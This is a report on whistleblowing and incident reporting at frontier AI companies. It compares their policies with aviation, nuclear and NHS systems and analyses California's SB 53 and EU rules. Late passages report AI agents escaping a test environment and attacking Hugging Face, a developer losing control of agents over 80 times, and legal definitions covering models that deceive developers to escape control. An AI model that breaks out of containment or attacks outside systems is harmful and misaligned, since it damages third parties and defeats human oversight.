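A company gets zero for any feature the institute has no information about, so the scores depend on openness as well as quality. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five US companies that did not answer the 2025 survey. Meta answered in 2026, and its score more than doubled. Some of that rise may reflect real improvements, but Meta could have gained many of the points just by describing features it already had. xAI did not answer in 2026, so the institute reused xAI's earlier answers.

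The order of the top three means little. In 2026 the institute gave OpenAI zero on whether investigators can communicate with anonymous reporters, although OpenAI's policy provides for this. Full marks would raise its overall score from 5.4 to 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback, although OpenAI's deadlines for these apply only to reports of misconduct. Without those marks, its score would fall from 5.4 to 4.6. Each change is at least as large as the gap between OpenAI and Google.

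The institute and AIWI also disagree on whether OpenAI has a separate route for complaints about senior executives. The institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having one, while AIWI could not find one in the policy. The institute may have relied on the survey, but an employee deciding whether to report the chief executive is more likely to read the policy.

In July 2026 the institute found no evidence that any of the nine companies measured how well its reporting system worked, had an outside body certify it, or watched for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation, so all nine scored zero on these features. Only Google got any points for letting employees appeal, and it got half marks.

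### Publishing the policy and publishing the results

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 organisations and individuals signed, including Transparency International, the Future of Life Institute and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The institute also gives companies credit for this openness in its index.

AIWI distinguishes two levels of openness. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its reporting policy, including who can report, who investigates, how long investigations take and what protection people get. It reaches Level 2 by publishing evidence of how the system works in practice. This could include the number of reports, what the company did about them, how many of the people who reported complained of retaliation or left the company, and whether staff know about the channel and trust it.

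AIWI tracks six developers, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic has published part of its own. None of the six has reached Level 2.

Large companies elsewhere are often more open. AIWI cites a 2024 study which found that 54% of about 70 companies in the Netherlands published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The Future of Life Institute notes that Microsoft, which its index does not grade, publishes such figures every year.

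A count of reports is ambiguous on its own. The share of employees who left within a year of making a report, compared with the share among similar colleagues, would be more informative. A company with only five safety reports in a year could expose somebody by describing them, but it could still publish totals covering several years, or let an outside auditor read the cases and publish an overall judgement.

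### Why companies keep their policies private

The companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. When the Future of Life Institute asked them why in the 2025 survey, xAI left the explanation blank, and Anthropic replied that it expected to share more soon, which it did. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

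Transformer suggests that executives fear encouraging staff to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. That fear is a reason to limit what employees may disclose, as OpenAI does by forbidding them to reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects. But it hardly justifies hiding a whistleblowing policy, which describes procedures and contains no secrets about models.

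Other reasons are easier to understand, although the companies have not given them publicly. Someone has to check an internal document before release, and readers can learn little from the document alone about how managers treat people who use the channel. Publishing it also makes the company easier to criticise, and perhaps to sue, if it breaks its promises. AIWI wrote in *Call on AI Companies* (2025), the post that announced the campaign, that it had good reason to think several companies' policies broke EU law, but it did not name the companies or publish its evidence. The group's founder, Karl Koch, said that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, but he declined to identify the company.

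### Whether staff know and trust the channels

A policy that nobody outside the company has seen could work well if employees know about it and trust it, but the little evidence available suggests that many do not. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier developers, and reports that a large share did not know of their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. One person said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected reporting to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee had taken training on how to report.

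AIWI has not said how many people it interviewed or how it chose them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group may trust their employers less than their colleagues do, so the interviews cannot show how common these views are. AIWI also had a fairly good impression of the reporting system at one or more of the companies, but did not name them.

Some of the distrust may be justified. AIWI cites research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that internal reports are riskier than external ones, because if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up about nine in ten retaliation cases even if everyone faced the same risk. Still, an employer cannot easily punish someone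 without knowing who made the report, and an internal report often reveals that.

The Future of Life Institute's index suggests a better measure: an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the developers in AIWI's campaign has published such a survey. A company could also copy Soltes and have an outside auditor submit an invented safety concern through its reporting channel. The auditor could record how long the company took to reply, whether the person who replied understood the problem, and whether the report reached anyone who could delay a launch.

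## Reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and hospitals

A company that runs its own reporting channel decides who reads the reports and what happens next. Aviation, nuclear power and England's National Health Service (NHS) have added systems that somebody outside the employer runs or supervises. The oldest began 50 years ago and has received more than two million reports.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

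On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain near Dulles Airport in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

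The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

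Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance and flies 500 feet too low. She reports the mistake on a form, with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts read each report within five working days, and that one may phone her to clarify it. NASA then removes anything that could identify her, returns the time-stamped strip without keeping a copy, and destroys the original report.

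The FAA may not use her report against her. If it learns of the mistake in some other way, such as from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
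- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that a pilot filed a report. Pilots may therefore report partly to protect themselves, which helps explain why they use the system so much.

The protection has limits. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), without removing the names. The waiver also requires the pilot's conduct to be "inadvertent", which is open to interpretation. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which a pilot lost the waiver because the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, agreed that his conduct was not deliberate but found that it was not inadvertent either.

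### What two million reports produced

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of reports without names, though it does not check whether they are true.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but some of its alerts lead directly to changes. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X". After another, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and arranged a correction. NASA also credits ASRS with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

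It is much harder to tell how many accidents the system has prevented, and NASA itself calls the number "unknowable". Flying has become far safer since 1976, but engines, simulators and collision warnings have all improved too. The TWA crash also helped persuade the FAA to require alarms that warn crews when they are about to hit the ground, and this requirement came at almost the same time as ASRS. Every American pilot gained access to ASRS at once, so there is no comparison group. Britain copied the system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Australia in 1988, but fatal accidents are too rare for comparisons between countries to be very informative. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 11.8 fatal airliner accidents a year worldwide from 2020 to 2024.

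Report counts from these systems are as ambiguous as those from company hotlines. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, attributes a rise in reports since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a fall in reports from US charter operators as an encouraging sign that safety measures work, though the foundation is also watching for "reporting fatigue".

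Information can also accumulate without anyone acting on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had come close there more than 15,000 times in just over three years, and very close 85 of those times. Pilots had filed voluntary reports about such encounters, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

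### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had software called MCAS that lowered the plane's nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

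Boeing had commercial reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. The FAA had also delegated much of the design checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, later published by a US House committee, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

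In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but Boeing continued. Investigators blamed the 737 MAX crashes mainly on the MCAS flight-control software and on what Boeing had told pilots and regulators about it, so a pause might not have prevented them.

The day before a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, a different crew had the same failure on the same aircraft and landed safely, but their written report left out some of the most alarming symptoms. The next month, an American captain wrote in a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) that the MAX's flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient", but airlines kept flying the MAX until after the second crash.

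The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works best on defects that nobody wants to keep, such as an error in a chart. Boeing, by contrast, had a reason to keep the 737 MAX's design, because changing it would have taken money and time. Widder and colleagues found the same divide in software between unintended bugs and features that someone had ordered.

Boeing's reporting problems continued after the crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The next month, a group of experts appointed by the FAA found that employees doubted whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing later said that reports to its internal channel had risen by more than 500% in the first two months of the year. Employees may have trusted the channel more, been more alarmed, or both.

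Some staff had already gone outside the company. John Barnett, a former quality manager, accused Boeing of retaliating against him for raising concerns about its factory in South Carolina. He died by suicide in March 2024, the week he was giving evidence in his case. In April, the engineer Sam Salehpour told the US Senate that Boeing took shortcuts when joining sections of the 787 and that managers had threatened him for objecting. Boeing said the plane was safe.

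### Millstone

In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, discovered that crews at the company's Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut were routinely moving all of its hot fuel into a storage pool at once. The plant's licence treated this as an emergency measure. Galatis pressed his managers for about 18 months before going to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and then learned that NRC staff had known about the practice for years.

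He filed a formal petition in 1995, and *Time* magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month, all three Millstone reactors were out of service. NRC investigators found a wider range of safety problems and a long history of managers mistreating staff who raised concerns. In October 1996, the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent body to oversee it. The company had to satisfy the NRC on both this and its equipment before restarting a reactor. Millstone 3 restarted in 1998 and Millstone 2 in 1999, but Millstone 1 never did.

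The NRC considers retaliation a safety problem even when the worker's complaint is mistaken. Its inspectors can examine only a small part of a plant, so they rely on workers to report what they see. A manager who punishes one worker may discourage many others from reporting, including some who know about a real defect.

### How the nuclear regulator uses complaints

The NRC expects every plant to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. It calls the opposite a "chilled" work environment. Workers can also take an allegation directly to the NRC. The agency received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Over five years, it substantiated about 22% of the concerns about reactors.

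Retaliation, which the NRC calls discrimination, was one of the most common subjects. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. The NRC also offers mediation before it investigates. It made 18 offers in 2024, eight of which led to agreements to mediate.

The NRC looks more closely at a plant that draws many allegations, but it does not treat the number as proof that the plant has a problem. In 2024 it received a median of three allegations per reactor site from workers and anonymous sources. A site with two reactors gets a closer review if it has more than three times the median. The two sites above that threshold were Saint Lucie in Florida, with 20 allegations, and Quad Cities in Illinois, with 11.

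At Saint Lucie, inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their bosses. At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and found that the environment for raising concerns was adequate. The two plants had shown similar warning signs for different reasons, and the NRC could find this out only by talking to staff.

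The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists only three allegations for each site in 2025. The fall at Saint Lucie may not have resulted from the changes made after the inspection, because the number also fell at Quad Cities, where inspectors had not found a chilled environment, and unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A follow-up inspection at Saint Lucie in March 2025 is better evidence of improvement, because it found no new safety culture issues.

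A high number of reports to the NRC also means something different from a high number on a company hotline. Stubben and Welch linked heavy use of internal systems to fewer lawsuits, but a worker may go to the NRC because the internal system failed.

### Disagreement inside the regulator

The NRC has separate procedures for its own staff who think it is about to approve something unsafe. They can formally refuse to concur with a draft decision. Once the NRC has settled its position, they can file a "differing professional opinion" on a technical, legal or policy issue (NRC, 2023).

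The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to take 59 business days to resolve refusals to concur. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports a new target of 11 to 15 business days, which the NRC adopted after Congress told it to keep delays in proportion to the safety significance of a disagreement. The shorter target could make answers less thorough, but it reduces the risk that they arrive too late to matter. It would suit AI launches better than the EU's three-month deadline for feedback.

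Linking these procedures to fewer accidents is no easier than it is in aviation. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes clear evidence that plants have performed better since 2000, but the improvement may have other causes. The industry created its own body to inspect plants and share lessons after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and owners earn more when reactors run without interruption. The procedures can also fail. In 2002, six years after the Millstone shutdown, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. Staff had seen signs of the leak for years.

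In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, together with others, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. If inspectors spend less time interviewing staff as a result, the NRC will be less likely to discover another case like the one at Saint Lucie.

### Guardians in English hospitals

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, suffered serious neglect. Some went without food, water or help to reach a toilet. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, reported problems dozens of times, and colleagues threatened her. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry, then reviewed how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns. After his 2015 report, NHS trusts began appointing "Freedom to Speak Up Guardians" in October 2016. The guardians help staff raise concerns, and they press managers for a response.

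Guardians handled 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). The number then levelled off, with 18,113 cases in the six months to September 2025. Of these, 17% involved patient safety or quality, while 42% involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour. In 2.6% of cases, staff indicated they had suffered for speaking up. Fewer than a third gave feedback, and about 74% of those who did said they would speak up again.

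The rise in cases did not make NHS staff more confident that their employers would act. The 2025 staff survey found a large gap between feeling safe to speak and expecting a response:

| Type of concern | Felt safe raising it | Trusted their organisation to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

All four figures were lower than in 2024, and the overall score for speaking up was the lowest in five years. Guardians may have made retaliation seem less likely without raising people's expectations that a report will lead to action. Near and Miceli suspected that people who see a report as futile stay quiet however safe they feel. If they are right, the second column matters more than the first.

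No evaluation has shown that guardians made patients safer. For *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians' in NHS acute and mental*, Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) interviewed 87 guardians and studied six trusts in detail. Some guardians worked full time, while others fitted the role around another job and had no budget. The researchers concluded that guardians' work varied so much that comparing their effectiveness would mean little unless a study accounted for the differences. They also found that most trusts had invested minimal resources in the role. One guardian told them there was "just no time to think" (NIHR, *Freedom to Speak Up Guardians need more support study finds*). Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2018), in *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, found in 51 earlier interviews that NHS leaders and policymakers already recognised that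 new procedures alone would not be enough.

Hospitals also record safety incidents in a separate and much larger system. The UK government's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* reports 2.2 million incidents for 2022, 71% of which caused no harm. Only about 3,000 incidents lead to a safety investigation. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* concluded that regulators should not judge a hospital's safety by its reporting rate.

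The same government review recommended abolishing the National Guardian's Office, which trained guardians and published their figures, on the grounds that making hospitals responsible for the guardians would draw more attention to staff concerns and speed up responses. The office closed on 30 June 2026. Trusts must still have guardians, but NHS England, which runs the health service, now supports them and collects the data, according to its document *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*. NHS England has paused national data collection for general practices and independent providers.

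England has thus moved away from the separation that the FAA thought essential in 1975. Some people NHS England consulted worried that guardians would be reluctant to seek advice from a regulator, and NHS England has promised to keep its support for guardians separate from its handling of whistleblowers' reports. Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff, but it is too early to tell whether they are right.

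### What AI development shares with these industries

| Condition | Aviation or nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator can waive the penalty people fear | The FAA can promise not to suspend a licence | Staff have no licence and mostly fear their employer |
| Similar incidents recur | Many crews fly the same approach | Companies use similar methods, but keep many details secret |
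| Everyone can see an accident | A crash is public, and the NTSB investigates it | Theft or misuse may go unnoticed, and AI has no equivalent of the NTSB |
| Companies do not compete on safety | Airlines and plant owners share lessons | Companies share some information, but race to release models |
| Reporters are hard to identify | Thousands of people report each month | A few colleagues may know about an incident |

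Immunity would work differently in AI. A regulator could waive a company's fine, which might encourage the company to report its own mistakes. But it could not protect an engineer the way the FAA protects a pilot, because the threat to her career comes from her employer, not the regulator. She would need legal protection or anonymity.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide. The NRC does not publish allegation figures for most of its smaller licensees because an employer could more easily work out who had complained. A safety team of ten at an AI company would have the same problem. An independent body could hold back a report until it had received similar ones from other companies, though that would delay urgent warnings.

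Competition may be the most serious obstacle to safety reporting in AI. A nuclear accident anywhere threatens every plant owner, because the public and regulators may turn against the whole industry. An AI disaster could have the same effect, which gives developers a reason to cooperate. But a company that reports a dangerous flaw may also have to delay a product while its rivals release theirs. Boeing faced this pressure when it developed the 737 MAX in competition with Airbus's new A320neo, even though the aviation industry routinely shares lessons.

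A reporting system like ASRS therefore seems most promising for mistakes that no company wants to repeat. The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests are an example. If one company discovers that a badly configured test has given a model access to the internet, a warning could help the others check their own tests the same day. Such a system is much less suited to an engineer who thinks her chief executive is releasing a product too early.

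### Incident reporting for AI

Several schemes borrow parts of these systems, but none seems to combine an independent recipient, protection for individual reporters and a waiver of penalties. The AI Incident Database began in 2020, and its founders cite aviation as a model. It relies mainly on press reports, so it misses most of what happens inside companies. MITRE, a non-profit that runs an aviation data-sharing programme for the FAA, launched a scheme in October 2024 for organisations to exchange anonymised accounts of AI incidents. NASA (2021) presented ASRS as a model for cybersecurity.

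In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement resembles the nuclear industry's sharing of lessons more than ASRS, because companies decide what to share and individual staff have no right to submit a report.

Governments have mostly required AI companies to report incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, and the EU's AI Act requires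 developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

California's definition mostly covers events that have already hurt someone, although it also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. ASRS, by contrast, was designed to collect near misses that would otherwise stay private, and it sends accidents to investigators. Under SB 53, a company that discovers it almost released a dangerous model may not have to report it, much like the airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain in 1974.

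## Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

An engineer may want to report that her company almost released a dangerous model, even though the company itself may have no duty to report it. In much of the United States, the law would protect her only if she reasonably believed the company had done something illegal.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, forbids employers in any industry to punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, whether to a government agency or to someone in the company who can deal with it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the section does not cover dangers that involve no violation of the law, and that new AI risks often involve no clear violation. Few laws specify how long a company must test a model or who may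 copy its weights.

Devin Kim, an engineer who had a leading role at xAI, claims in a lawsuit against the company that a co-founder dismissed him in September 2025 because he pressed for safety measures on the chatbot Grok. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his argument that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Under section 1102.5, a warning that Grok was dangerous would not be enough to protect him.

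Three trade groups defended the existing law when California's legislature was considering SB 53, which added protection for some reports of danger. In a letter reproduced in the bill analysis *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), they argued that a test based on illegality is clear, whereas researchers may disagree about which experiments are risky. They are right, but the test is clear partly because it excludes most of the dangers in question. The groups also wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects people who report dangers to public health or safety, but that law mainly protects employees of listed companies who report fraud.

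### Who can report what under SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

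The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The developer's work must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
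- escape the control of its developer or user.

LawAI notes that this excludes a cyberattack of any size if a human directs the model. It would also exclude a risk of 49 deaths, or one that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to the press or the public, even in an emergency. LawAI adds that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

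Other employees have no protection for reporting a catastrophic risk if no law has been broken, but SB 53 still helps them by making more conduct illegal. A large developer now breaks the law if it violates its own published safety framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation to a government agency.

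Companies have some control over what their staff can safely report, through the wording of their safety frameworks. If a framework promises two weeks of testing for biological risks, an employee who learns that the tests took two days can report a violation. She will find it much harder to show one if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing.

Nobody has yet settled who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Contractors are not covered, although developers often hire them to test models. A contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, though.

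SB 53's strictest duties, including publishing a framework, apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI found that only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both tests. The group has probably grown since then. Affiliates' revenue counts, so xAI probably passed the revenue test when it became part of SpaceX.

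### The internal channel and the remedies

A large developer must also provide a reasonable way for covered employees to report these concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing in it.

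The quarterly briefing deals with one weakness of internal channels, that executives can choose what the board sees. But whether an executive is excluded from receiving a report depends on how the employee writes it. If she describes weak security without accusing the executive responsible, he may receive a copy.

LawAI also found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee with a poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and have no claim if the company identified and punished her. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who made an anonymous report.

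An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She first has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in how the company treated her. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

She can also ask for a temporary order before the case is decided, such as one that stops a dismissal. The court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. A temporary order could matter more than eventual damages, because a dismissed engineer who waits years for a verdict will have lost access to the systems she was worried about.

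SB 53's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. The law's $1 million maximum applies to other breaches, such as violating a framework. Even the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large earns $10,000 in about 10 minutes. A lawsuit from a well-paid engineer would cost far more, so the fine adds little deterrence.

It is also unclear what the Attorney General can do about a report of danger, so SB 53 does more to protect the person who makes the report than to ensure that someone acts on it. The Attorney General can pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but LawAI notes that he has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

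### The late amendments

SB 53's sponsors accepted several changes just before it passed in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". The legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum fine for companies from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press reported that earlier drafts had protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and that amendments between 2 and 5 September limited protection to covered employees.

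Several early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard. It concluded that California had created an "illusion" of protection for AI staff.

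SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger resulting from a "foreseeable and material risk", even if no one has been harmed, so the article overstates its case when it describes the law as protecting staff mostly after harm has happened. The confusion may come from the definition of a critical safety incident, which usually requires harm. That definition helps determine who is a covered employee, but it does not limit what they may report.

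Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, made a related complaint that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. SB 53 requires reasonable cause for a belief, not proof, but that may not reassure an engineer deciding whether to risk her job. LawAI also expects the high threshold to discourage reports.

One change, however, broadened the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. In July 2025, the bill defined it as a risk that could cause more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law lowered the threshold to 50.

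Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, emphasised that the bill protects reports of unsafe practices that may be legal, which he believed was new. Such protection was new for most private employers in California, but not for the industries in the newspaper's comparison. Sophie Luskin, a critic of the law's whistleblower provisions, still called it a step forward because it gives employees a secure channel and requires companies to tell them their rights (Luskin, 2025).

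A laboratory experiment in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) offers some support for Gandhi's concern. Easily available protection produced more reports, both true and false, and the false ones made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Protection that depended more on the facts reduced these problems. These results are a better argument for requiring evidence, as SB 53 does, than for excluding contractors, who may have evidence as good as an employee's.

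### The first year

No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower provisions appears to have become public by early December 2026. Kim cannot use them, because xAI dismissed him before they took effect. The Attorney General may have received reports, but these are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 he must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports he has reviewed from covered employees. The first summary should show whether anyone has used this route, though he must leave out anything that would reveal a trade secret or endanger an employee's confidentiality.

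The known allegations that companies violated other parts of the law have come from outsiders. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for newer models. Although anyone can check whether a company has published a document, usually only insiders can tell whether it is true.

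California's largest action against an AI developer so far relies on older laws. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November, and the title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

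An attack like this one may not count as a critical safety incident. Under the rules for company reports, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack counts if it causes harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. Only certain cases of a model deceiving its developer count without such harm.

The case does show why a regulator might need insiders. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack and failed to follow its own policies. The company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he says it refused to give details of all the incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing his investigations. If so, an employee who had seen the warning signs could give him information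 that the company withheld.

### New York, the EU and Britain

New York protects more people than California does, and for reporting more kinds of danger. Its RAISE Act relies on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers contractors and protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough. A safety tester in New York is therefore better protected than one in San Francisco, where many more frontier AI staff work.

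The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members. It also protects their relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. If an employer punishes someone after a report, the employer has to prove it had a good reason. Whistleblowers can also go public in some circumstances, for example if the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act.

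The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas rather than dangers in general, but its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly violating them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A dangerous decision may therefore be a breach in the EU even if it is legal in California.

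The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it in any official EU language and remain anonymous, even when answering follow-up questions. But the directive did not cover breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026. For about eight months, the EU invited reports of such breaches without fully protecting the people who made them, unless the conduct also broke another rule the directive covered.

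The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 left that date unchanged but postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Staff who build those systems will have less to report until then, because their companies can't breach duties that don't yet apply. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

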